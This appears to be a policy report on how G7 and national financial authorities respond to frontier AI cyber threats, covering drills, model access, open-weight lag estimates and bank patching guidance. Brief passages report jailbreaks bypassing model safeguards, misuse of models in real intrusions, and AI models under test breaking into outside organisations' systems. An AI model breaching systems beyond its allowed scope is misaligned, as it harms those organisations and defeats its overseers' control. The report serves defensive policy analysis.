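The May exercise seems not to have covered AI in any depth. Anthropic had announced Mythos less than six weeks before the exercise ended, and a simulation for authorities in so many countries takes a long time to prepare, so the organisers had probably settled the main scenario before April. The ministers' decision to hold separate AI drills in October also suggests that the exercise had not dealt with the subject fully. The organisers could still have added an inject about AI at the last minute without disclosing it.

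The exercise was still useful preparation, since much of the response is the same however the attackers found the flaw. But procedures that worked in May might not be fast enough for an attack carried out largely by AI, or for one that used several new flaws in the same week.

### What the G7 decided in Bangkok

The ministers and governors met again in Bangkok on 15 October, at the time of the IMF's annual meeting. According to the Italian news agency Radiocor (2026), the French presidency reported in its statement that they had discussed how frontier AI models affect cyber risks in finance and how to strengthen "collective preparedness". The sentence Radiocor quotes does not mention exercises.

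On 16 October, Katayama told reporters that the ministers' deputies had discussed holding tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI models, and that the ministers had now approved the idea. Colliander (2026) relays her remarks from Reuters in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* ("AI attacks on banks are increasing"). An official at Japan's finance ministry added that the drills would simulate attacks using AI and test how financial authorities could respond. The authorities would use the results to check their existing procedures and revise their crisis handbooks.

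The French and Japanese accounts are consistent, since drills are an obvious way to strengthen preparedness. However, the public evidence that ministers approved the drills comes from one member. Katayama's announcement deserves more confidence than her May promise of "concrete measures" because she named a particular kind of exercise and her ministry explained its purpose. She could also draw on her colleagues' own views, because nearly all of the participants in the Bangkok meetings attended in person, as Akinai (2026) reports in *片山財務相、バンコクのG20に「ほぼ全員が本人出席、意味あった」* ("Finance Minister Katayama on the Bangkok G20: 'it mattered that nearly everyone attended in person'").

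The press added a third version. Before the French statement, the Financial Times reported that the G7 might hold tabletop exercises. Radiocor describes their purpose as assessing how dangerous frontier AI agents are, and considered the report partly confirmed by the French statement. This is a different project from the one the Japanese official described. Assessing an agent's danger requires running it against computer systems, as the British testers did with Mythos, whereas a tabletop exercise only lets finance officials discuss how they would respond to an attack.

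Officials had not announced a date for the drills by 17 October, according to EconoTimes. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology news site, reported the same day that officials had not published the drills' length or scenarios either. Finance ministries and central banks are to take part, and private banks may join them, depending on the scenario.

Nobody has publicly named the organiser of the AI drills. The Cyber Expert Group is the natural choice, because it has run the earlier exercises and has a strategy for more. But the idea came up among the ministers' deputies, the senior officials who prepare the finance meetings, and they may want to run a short discussion themselves. One advantage would be that the people who would have to make the decisions in a crisis would practise making them. It is also unclear from the announcements whether the AI drills are part of the group's long-term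 strategy or an addition to it.

Any drill after December will fall under the American G7 presidency. In July the US Treasury promised practical cooperation through the group but did not mention AI drills, though as co-chair it is well placed to organise them.

### What tabletop drills on AI could test

Tabletop exercises are a sensible place to start. They need no special equipment and, unlike more realistic exercises, few precautions to keep participants from mistaking them for a real attack. The G7 could therefore repeat them fairly easily each time AI developers release a much more capable model.

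The drills could also settle how a developer's warning would be passed on, which the Paris and Evian texts left open. For example, the US Treasury might receive a warning on a Friday evening about a widely used payment program whose supplier needs ten days to write a patch. Participants would have to decide who tells the supervisors in Rome and Tokyo, whether to tell the banks and how many people at each one, and whether the banks should stop using the program and what they would use instead.

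In a two-hour discussion, participants might find that no one at the table has the authority to pass the warning on, or that officials in three ministries each think it is their job. They might also find that a country's law stops its central bank from sharing the supplier's name. Finding such problems requires no knowledge of hacking, and the authorities could fix them before an attack.

The drills could also show whether the handbooks allow enough time. In more than 70% of cases in 2026, software suppliers barely had time to fix a flaw before attackers used it, according to IMF figures that Colliander cites. The share had risen by 20 percentage points in a year. Suppose a handbook gives national authorities a day to collect the facts before they call their foreign counterparts. If the attackers in the scenario reach a second country in three hours, the handbook would need rewriting.

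The drills need a realistic scenario, and finance officials cannot easily judge on their own whether a scenario is realistic. If the imagined AI attacker is too weak, they will come away falsely reassured, and if nothing can stop it, they will have little to practise. Developers and national cybersecurity agencies know much more about what the models can do, but none of the announcements lists them as participants. The organisers could at least ask them to check the scenario.

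South Korea, which is not a G7 member, would also have relevant experience. A series of attacks on its large banks, including Shinhan Bank and KB Kookmin Bank, exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people, and the hackers reportedly used advanced AI tools. Villeroy de Galhau suggested in 2019 that later exercises include countries outside the G7 and organisations outside finance, but the group reported no such participants in 2024 or 2026.

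A tabletop exercise cannot show whether a bank's defences would hold, because the organisers script the attack to succeed. Banks with excellent and terrible security could do equally well if their managers were equally good at making decisions. If a manager claims that the bank could restore its payment system in 48 hours, nobody in the room can check. To find out, the bank would have to rebuild the system from its backups and time it. Penetration tests on live systems are a much better guide to whether attackers could get in.

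On the day of the Bangkok meeting, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned that banks could no longer rely on their defences to withstand attacks using AI, and the Bank was working with them on far-reaching recovery plans. In August, the chair of the Financial Stability Board had urged financial firms to make sure they could respond and recover (FSB, 2026). If some attacks are going to succeed, it makes sense to practise the response in exercises that begin with a successful attack.

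Officials may also treat the drills as a performance. The G7 warned in 2020 against encouraging participants to "play to pass", because they may then hide the weaknesses that the exercise is supposed to reveal. The temptation will be greater if ministers are waiting to announce a success. The group could reduce that temptation by publishing how many problems each exercise uncovered and how many of them the authorities had fixed a year later. Attackers would learn very little from these two numbers, and the public would have some evidence that the exercises were useful.

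## Access to the models: Japan and the proposed trusted-partners scheme

Finance ministers and leaders called for better information sharing on frontier AI in 2026, but most of the information was in the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI knew what their models could do, and the members of Project Glasswing knew which flaws Mythos had found in their own software. The US Treasury was in regular contact with the developers. Other G7 authorities and banks mostly got this information second-hand. In Paris, the United States gave the other members what Katayama called a "very detailed explanation", but most of them could not check it.

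Briefings can help supervisors understand how dangerous a model is, but they give a bank little information about its own systems. Suppose an American bank uses Mythos and finds a flaw in a database program that a bank in Osaka also runs. A warning would help the Osaka bank protect the database, but not the code its own staff wrote decades ago to connect the database to its cash machines. Nobody abroad has scanned that code, so the bank has to run a capable model itself or hire someone who can.

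### Japan's route to the models

Katayama met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent twice in Tokyo, for a two-hour dinner on 11 May and for 35 minutes the next morning. Katayama said they agreed that allies should respond together and stop unfriendly countries from turning the technology into a weapon. She thought China could catch up within six months or a year.

She later disclosed that the Americans had promised the Japanese government and trusted Japanese financial institutions access to Mythos itself, as well as information. A reporter reminded her that Bessent had spoken of two weeks, and she replied, "When they say two weeks, it sometimes turns into four weeks," according to the transcript in Mondo Visione's *OpenAI* (2026).

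The working group that Katayama had proposed in April first met on 14 May. *Japan’s bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* (Okasaka, 2026) put its membership at 36 public and private bodies, from the largest banks to internet banks, along with the Bank of Japan. Osamu Terai, chief information security officer of the banking group Mizuho, chaired the group. The group's agenda covered what to do when someone finds a vulnerability, how to defend against attacks, and how to cope if a threat cannot be fully contained.

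The Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI were also members. This gave Japan's authorities regular contact with two developers, which the G7 Cyber Expert Group lacks, but did not give the banks access to a model. The Financial Services Agency said Japanese banks were increasingly interested in Mythos but did not say whether any had formally asked for it.

In Paris on 18 May, Katayama called for like-minded countries to share access to the models. She reported that none of the others had been "particularly negative" and that many expected to move in the same direction. This is weak evidence of an agreement, since only the United States and its companies could grant access.

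Japan's first access came from OpenAI. On 29 May, Katayama met the company's chief strategy officer, who told her that OpenAI would provide "certain financial institutions in Japan" with GPT-5.5-Cyber. A memorandum set out the arrangement, which OpenAI had coordinated with the US government. When reporters asked whether the banks already had access, Katayama said she understood that they did and that the work would now begin. She would not name the banks, saying only that they were major institutions "of the kind you would imagine".

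"Until now, we had not had access to frontier AI," she said. Anthropic had announced Mythos 52 days earlier.

Katayama did not know why Mythos was taking longer, but she mentioned an executive order that the US government was considering and Mythos's relationship with the Department of War. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months over limits on military use of its models, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. If Katayama's guess was right, this dispute was delaying security checks at Japanese banks. She said that OpenAI faced no such constraints.

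The memorandum also left open how other firms would benefit. Katayama wanted to feed what the banks learned into the working group, and she expected technology suppliers that work for several large banks to carry lessons between them. This seems realistic for shared systems. But she could not promise the same for hospitals or power companies, because the contracts were between private firms and those sectors lacked the same relationships of trust.

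### Access in Europe, Britain and Canada

No European bank had received Mythos by 16 June, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). The European Union was still seeking access to study what the model meant for its members. The EU was therefore behind Japan, whose large banks at least had OpenAI's model.

Britain's government was in a much better position because it had its own evidence about what the models could do. Its testing body, AISI, had evaluated Mythos. AISI later helped to test the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with restrictions for general use, in the weeks before its launch. Other countries also used AISI's findings. When a reporter asked Katayama whether GPT-5.5 mattered as much as Mythos, she cited AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 had passed a certain threshold.

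However, a government institute evaluating a model is different from banks having access to it. AISI can tell the Bank of England that a model is good at writing exploits, but it does not search each bank's private code for flaws. Rose and colleagues did not say whether they counted British banks as European.

Canada belongs to the Five Eyes, so its cybersecurity agency has an established route for receiving American intelligence. Canada may therefore get warnings earlier than France, Germany, Italy or Japan. Its membership doesn't establish whether any Canadian bank could use the models, and contracts for access are usually private.

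The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June affected all users, including those with close ties to Washington. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US order barred every foreign national from using the models, including the company's own foreign employees, so Anthropic had to disable both models for all its customers. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday in Washington, when it was 11:21 p.m. in Paris and early Saturday morning in Tokyo.

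### The trusted-partners scheme

The ban gave the other G7 members an urgent reason to ask for an exemption. At the opening dinner in Evian three days later, several delegates discussed one with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It would allow a limited number of "trusted partners" outside the United States to use the most advanced American models. Rose and colleagues, whose account came from three diplomatic sources, reported that the partners could be countries or companies.

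Who got access would have depended largely on whether the trusted partners were countries or companies. If France were a partner, French authorities could presumably decide which banks needed the models most, including small ones. If the partners were companies, the US government and the developers would choose them, and would probably start with large international banks. A French payment processor unknown to US officials might never get access, even if hundreds of banks relied on it.

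*G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) reported that the leaders put the idea to the heads of the AI companies at a lunch on 17 June. There, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a broader proposal for a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported their proposal, but the lunch produced nothing binding, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

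Lutnick used the phrase "certain trusted partners" on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to restore some access to Mythos 5. This arrangement was separate from the scheme proposed at Evian. Anthropic described the recipients as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that they were American firms.

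Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls altogether, so the scheme lost its original purpose of providing exemptions from the ban. The change resulted from two weeks of talks between Anthropic and the US government. In return, the company agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models.

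Other countries' access remained uncertain. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. At the US government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. An executive order President Trump signed in June also set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a new model up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. Even a foreign bank that was a trusted partner could therefore get a model up to a month after the US government.

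A standing G7 scheme would still have been useful after June because it could have set out in advance which banks and suppliers would keep their access during an American security review. Without one, ministers had to raise the matter at a dinner.

### Who should get the models?

The main argument for wider access is that defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. Katayama made this argument in Paris. At Evian, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen added that both sides would benefit if the EU used the best models, since "our financial systems are interconnected", techpartner.news reported. Her point is strong for banks, because if a German clearing house fails after being unable to find its own flaws, its American members will also have to wait for their money.

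More than 100 security researchers objected that the June ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Anthropic made a similar complaint, saying that the technique behind the ban was essentially asking Fable 5 to read code and fix the flaws, which defenders do every day with other models.

The Chinese company Z.ai argued for much wider access when it launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, in August. According to Baptista and Chen, it said that small security teams and open-source software developers should have advanced tools too, not only the few customers of closed models.

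One argument against wider access is the risk of misuse. A model that helps a bank find flaws in its payment software will also help a thief who gets the bank's login. Each additional organisation has employees and contractors who could leak access. Unauthorised users had already gained access through an outside vendor when Glasswing had only about 50 members, and by June about 200 firms had Mythos.

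The US government also worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards with prompts known as jailbreaks. Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had raised the concern, according to Cyber Security News. Anthropic thought the evidence was far too weak to justify the ban, but conceded that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

Open-weight models carry a greater risk because the developer cannot withdraw them or ban a user. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about such models when GLM-5.3 came out, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. His warning could still be right even though OpenAI sells a closed competitor. The same week, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model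 is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Several European lawmakers objected instead to relying on American permission at all. They called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to develop its own AI. The risk of a cutoff is a good reason for a bank to have a second model ready, but not to refuse the first one, because the bank would then lack the tool all year to avoid losing it for three weeks.

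The case for giving access to carefully chosen banks and suppliers abroad seems stronger to me than the case for keeping access mostly American. Leaks are a real danger, but the risk depends more on how well each organisation protects its access than on its country. The benefits of making a model available to everyone are much harder to weigh against the risks, and they depend partly on how soon attackers would get something similar anyway.

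### How long could restricted access have kept the ability scarce?

Restricting Mythos could keep its abilities scarce only until someone released a similar model without effective safeguards. Researchers usually estimate that time from the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, so by that estimate an open-weight equivalent would have been due between 7 October and 7 November.

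Other estimates of the lag give different dates:

| Estimate | Lag | Open-weight equivalent of Mythos due |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 93 days | 9 July |
| Cybersecurity, AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 7 August to 7 November |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 7 October to 7 November |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the 93-day figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. That is too short for this purpose. In July, the best open-weight models were still some way behind. According to NIST, the American standards institute, Kimi K3 scored only 32% on ExploitBench, although it beat the previous open-weight leader.

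AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the release dates of open-weight and closed models with similar results. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on simulated networks. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months. AISI cautioned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

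The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Open-weight developers would take as long to match Mythos as they had taken to match earlier models.
- The clock started with the announcement, although Anthropic had been using the model internally for weeks before that.
- No attacker stole Mythos, got in through a member of Glasswing or jailbroke a closed model of similar ability.
- A similar score on tests means a similar ability to attack real systems.

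The third assumption is the shakiest. Since GPT-5.5 was nearly as capable as Mythos, scarcity also depended on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

GLM-5.3 offers a way to check the estimate. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and released the weights about two weeks later, after security partners had tested it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) says that models with capabilities similar to Mythos "have now arrived". It also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. If GLM-5.3 counts as equivalent to Mythos, restricted access gave a head start of about 143 days, or less than five months.

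The authors work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for Mythos (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

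The best closed models went from 165 in April to 171 in October, or about one point a month. If open-weight models closed their five-point gap at that pace after GLM-5.3's release, they would reach 165 around the end of January 2027, nearly ten months after Mythos. But progress comes in jumps, and some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so I would not put much weight on that date. A lag of five to seven months is most plausible. The lower end is more relevant to banks, because an attacker doesn't need a model quite as good as Mythos to exploit a badly protected supplier.

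By that measure, Japan's 52-day wait for its first frontier model took up a quarter to a third of the available time. The banks that received GPT-5.5-Cyber on 29 May had about 13 weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3. In that time they had to learn to use the model, search their systems, and get their suppliers to fix whatever they found. European banks that still had no access in mid-June had at most ten or eleven weeks.

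Some commentators thought the restrictions were already pointless by June. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that powerful hacking abilities could no longer be kept from malicious users. That claim was premature, given the test results of the following months, but it was right about the trend.

Defenders may still be exposed after a supplier has written a patch. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the group's researchers used GLM-5.3 in late October to build working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000.

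## Countermeasures published by national and international authorities

On 15 May 2026, four days before the Paris communiqué, three British authorities told financial firms how to prepare for frontier AI. Authorities in New York, Japan and the euro area did the same within two months. The G7 Cyber Expert Group therefore has plenty of material for its work on best practices, much of it written by its own members.

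### The British joint statement

HM Treasury, the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority wrote that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". They added that the models worked faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost, and that firms which had underinvested in basic security would become increasingly exposed.

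This judgement goes a little further than the published tests. AISI had seen Mythos take over a simulated company network, but only in some attempts and with nobody defending it. Japan's Financial Services Agency was more careful a week later in *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions in Response to Changes in Threat* (2026), which cited AISI and noted that nobody had yet established whether these models could break into well-defended systems. The British advice applies either way, since the same measures also help against weaker attackers.

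The authorities first addressed boards and senior managers, who should understand the risks well enough to set a direction and oversee the staff managing those risks. Spending should reflect the threat, including the extra danger from old systems that their makers no longer support. Firms should also consider whether they have the right insurance.

The authorities wanted firms to be able to rank and fix vulnerabilities faster, more often and in much larger numbers. Firms should automate this work where appropriate and limit the disruption it causes. They should also know which outside applications, services and open-source code they use, and be ready for suppliers to report many vulnerabilities at once.

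The authorities said firms should control who can use their systems, and secure their networks and data, so that an attacker's model has fewer weaknesses to exploit. Firms should consider automated and AI-based defences that can keep up with an AI-driven attack. They should also be able to recover quickly, and the authorities referred them to a set of effective practices from October 2025.

According to a note at the end, the statement sets no new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless describes it as a clear signal of how the FCA will apply its existing rules.

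The biggest gap is the lack of a numerical target for "more quickly", so a bank that cuts its patching time from six weeks to five would satisfy the wording.

### Counterparts in the euro area, Japan and the United States

On 7 July, the chair of the European Central Bank's (ECB) Supervisory Board wrote to the chief executives of the euro area's most significant banks. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), requires each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. Supervisors will discuss each plan with the bank and monitor its progress. The ECB will also compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

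To free up time for the banks, the ECB also moved the deadline for its yearly IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider postponing other supervisory work case by case.

Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) explains that the ECB based its letter on the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which is binding. The letter itself is not a law, but a bank that ignored it would invite questions about whether it complied with the act.

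Japan set the shortest timetable, with roughly one month as a guideline for carrying out nine measures. The Financial Services Agency sent out its request on 22 May, eight days after the working group of banks, suppliers and officials first met. Many of the measures are more practical than the British ones. For example, the agency asked banks to check that their maintenance contracts cover patching at night and on holidays, and to consider moving IT staff from other projects. The request has no penalties, but the agency supervises the recipients and called for their top executives to be personally involved.

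In the United States, the most detailed guidance came from a state regulator, the New York Department of Financial Services. It published two letters on 21 May, one on periods of heightened cyber threat and one on frontier AI, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*. The law firm Orrick (2026) lists the main recommendations as handling vulnerabilities faster, working with suppliers on important dependencies, having people review AI-written code before use, and monitoring more closely. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026) notes that the regulator described the new measures as best practices that may go beyond Part 500, New York's binding cybersecurity rule.

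Federal regulators were less specific. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, wanted boards and managers to take an active part in preventing incidents, but oversight to depend on a bank's size and complexity, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners in November. However, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) covers banks' own use of AI in ordinary business, not its use by attackers.

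| | Form | What it asks for | Binding law behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 15 May | Joint statement | Action in several areas, with no deadline | Operational resilience rules |
| New York, 21 May | Two guidance letters | Measures for firms to consider | Part 500 |
| Japan, 22 May | Request from the regulator | Nine measures in about a month | None cited |
| Euro area, 7 July | Letter to chief executives | Action plan by 31 October | Digital Operational Resilience Act |

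A binding American rule requires banks to tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours. Pape (2026) reports in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that the regulators have promised to disclose their own breaches to banks within 72 hours, but only in an unenforceable memo.

Guidance also depends on examiners who are willing to press banks to follow it. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged federal regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The same month, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that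 banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks from AI.

### What the FSI paper found

In September, the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, published a comparison of these responses as Occasional Paper 28. Yong and two co-authors reviewed what authorities had done in 11 jurisdictions: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The review included letters, speeches, press conferences and new task forces, and the authorities commented on the paper. The paper shows what authorities have asked banks to do, but not whether the banks have done it.

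The main finding is that authorities want banks to follow existing rules faster and more thoroughly, and have not created separate rules for AI-assisted attacks. Most call for boards that can decide quickly, faster patching, better recovery, closer attention to suppliers, and more information sharing. There is also broad support for proportionality, meaning that a small bank need not do everything a large one does.

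This agreement is useful to the G7 group, which needs wording that all its members accept. It is weaker evidence that the measures work, because the authorities read each other's papers. The ECB's letter, for instance, ends with a reading list of 13 items that includes guidance from Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore but nothing by the G7 Cyber Expert Group.

The paper discusses disagreements less, but its examples show several. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, created a division for short, targeted IT inspections, while the Federal Reserve stressed that banks should have flexibility. Hong Kong is working with its banks to develop a new framework for testing how well they respond and recover. Less than two weeks after the US order that made Anthropic shut down two models, Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, warned that a foreign government's decision could cut banks off from an AI provider.

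APRA also encouraged organisations with early access to frontier models to share what they learned about vulnerabilities and defences with those that lacked such access. This is probably the paper's most useful idea for the G7 group, since it addresses both information sharing and unequal access. The American government has taken a more centralised approach, with an executive order that set up a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate the discovery, checking and patching of flaws across critical infrastructure, including banks.

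### How the main measures work

**Faster patching** starts with deciding which flaws to fix first. Banks have usually based this on severity scores from 0 to 10 and on whether an exploit is already available. The Financial Services Agency warned that attackers increasingly use low-scoring flaws as well. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system, wrote in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that frontier models can also combine several minor flaws into a serious one. For example, one flaw might reveal the user names of a bank's staff and another might allow unlimited guesses at passwords. Each might get a low score, but together they could let an attacker log in.

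A bank that can't install a patch quickly can use a "virtual patch" until it can. This is a filter in front of the vulnerable system that recognises and blocks attempts to exploit the flaw. The filter only covers traffic that passes through it, and a new variant of the attack may get past.

**Knowing its software and suppliers**, through an inventory such as a software bill of materials, helps a bank identify which patches it needs. The ECB reminded banks that they remain fully accountable for the services they outsource. Japan's regulator noted that many banks may need the same supplier's engineers in the same week. The supplier may then have too few engineers to serve them all, even if its contracts promise patching within two days, so the agency told banks to decide in advance which systems could wait.

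**Limiting how far an intruder can move** reduces the damage from a break-in. In 2025 attackers took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer they entered to others on the network, 65% less than the year before, according to CrowdStrike figures that Adrian and colleagues cite. A bank can divide its network into sections, so that a receptionist's laptop can't connect to the payment system. It can also give each employee only the access the job requires, and ask administrators for a second proof of identity as well as a password. These barriers work even if the attacker used a flaw that nobody knew about. They are hardest to build around old systems, which are often the most important ones.

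**Defensive AI** can search a bank's code for flaws, detect unusual behaviour and speed up investigations. When intruders got into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models, in July, the company used AI to go through more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The ECB wants banks to assess the risks of such tools first and keep people in charge of them, but a tool that has to wait for a person's approval may be slower than the attacker. Yong and co-authors warn that firms with weak basic security should not expect AI to make up for it.

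**Tested recovery** is for attacks that succeed. The most demanding version is rebuilding from "bare metal", which means reinstalling everything on empty machines from trusted copies. In June, Breeden asked whether authorities should require key firms to be able to do this or to keep a completely separate backup system. She also raised the idea of one bank taking over another's basic services, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme has allowed since 2022. She presented these as open questions. Taking over another bank's services would require rival banks to prepare together long before an attack.

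One case supports the emphasis on ordinary security. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single attacker used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal more than 150 gigabytes of data. Gambit Security, which investigated the attack, concluded that standard measures such as patching and dividing up networks could have dealt with many of the flaws. But those models were older and weaker than Mythos, so the case is weaker evidence of how well the same measures would work now.

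### A patching example

The ESRB estimates that defenders used to have weeks to patch a flaw before exploits became widely available, and that frontier AI has cut this to hours. Yong and co-authors put it at "minutes", which is probably an extreme case. They cite British industry guidance in which the time firms take to fix flaws is expected to fall from weeks to days, and sometimes hours.

None of these sources gives exact figures for a typical bank, so suppose a bank normally takes three weeks to install a patch and an attacker needs 12 hours to build an exploit. If the supplier announces the flaw and releases the patch at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the attacker has a working exploit by 9 p.m. that day.

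| Bank installs the patch after | Time it remains vulnerable to the exploit |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 492 hours |
| 3 days | 60 hours |
| 24 hours | 12 hours |

Patching in three days instead of three weeks removes 88% of the exposure, but 60 hours is still more than 120 times the 29 minutes an average attacker needs to start moving through a network. Even a bank that patches within a day is open to attack through the first night. The authorities therefore combine faster patching with virtual patches, segmented networks and recovery plans.

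Most organisations are far from the bottom row. According to Verizon figures cited by Yong and co-authors, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of critical vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches and through stolen or misused passwords in 13%. These figures cover all kinds of organisations, and banks may well do better.

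The example also assumes the patch is available on the first day. A patching schedule does not help against a zero-day until the supplier has written a patch.

### When the patch causes the outage

The British authorities mention the operational risks of faster patching only briefly. Japan's regulator is franker about them, suggesting that banks consider narrowing the tests they run before installing a patch and warning top executives that this may lead to more system failures.

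The number of patches affects how often services are disrupted, as does the quality of the testing. If 1% of a bank's patches disrupt a service, a bank that installs ten a month can expect a disruption about every ten months. If it installs 100 a month, it can expect one every month, even if it tests each patch as carefully as before. If hurried testing doubles the failure rate, it can expect two a month.

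Financial rules contribute to the delay. The ESRB notes that they require banks to test changes and carry out structured risk assessments, which keeps systems stable but slows defences. The ECB's answer is to use a quicker procedure for urgent fixes and to start with internet-facing systems. This seems right because an attacker anywhere can try an exploit on a bank's login page, so a small risk of an outage is worth taking there. An internal system behind several barriers can usually wait for proper tests.

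Yong and co-authors report that the Institute of International Finance, a banking industry association, argues that supervisors should treat planned downtime for patching as a sign of responsible security, not as a failure. Banks have an interest in that argument, but it's a good one, because customers lose much less if internet banking closes for two hours early on Sunday than if it crashes at noon on payday.

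Japan's regulator asks banks to set criteria for shutting down a service on their own initiative when the danger is high. A bank that had set these criteria in advance would be less likely to keep a vulnerable system running because nobody wanted to be responsible for turning it off. The G7 group could usefully collect such criteria, since in its 2025 AI statement it only asked firms whether they had updated their incident plans.

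### Warnings from the FSB and the IMF

The most prominent international warning of the summer came from Andrew Bailey as chair of the Financial Stability Board. In a letter to G20 ministers and governors dated 28 August, he wrote that "the most immediate concern is the potential impact of frontier AI on cyber risk", according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. The sentence appears in a passage on frontier AI, so he seems to rank cyber risk first among the dangers from AI, not among all threats to finance. The letter also covers government debt, private credit and investors who borrow heavily to buy shares.

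The letter followed several incidents in which AI models under test had broken into outside organisations' systems.

Bailey's advice to firms was similar to the national authorities' advice. He asked for strong recovery, including from bare metal, and for resilience at the suppliers many firms depend on. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes his warning that faster patching could itself create "operational and resilience challenges" if firms do not adapt their testing and recovery.

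Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, made a more unusual request to governments, calling for steps to support the safe and responsible release of AI models "on a global basis". Bank supervisors can make banks patch faster, but they have no say over when a developer releases a model, whereas governments might. The FSB (2026) promised only to look at what it could do within its mandate and expertise, which do not extend to regulating AI companies.

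In its own warning in May, the IMF called on governments to treat cyber resilience as a core part of financial stability policy rather than a technical matter, according to City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis*. In their IMF note the following month, Adrian and colleagues argued that the main danger was familiar attacks reaching many firms at once through shared software, rather than new kinds of attack. They thought limiting access to a few powerful models would not be enough. Yong and co-authors later reported that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, had matched leading closed models on some cybersecurity benchmarks, which supports that view.

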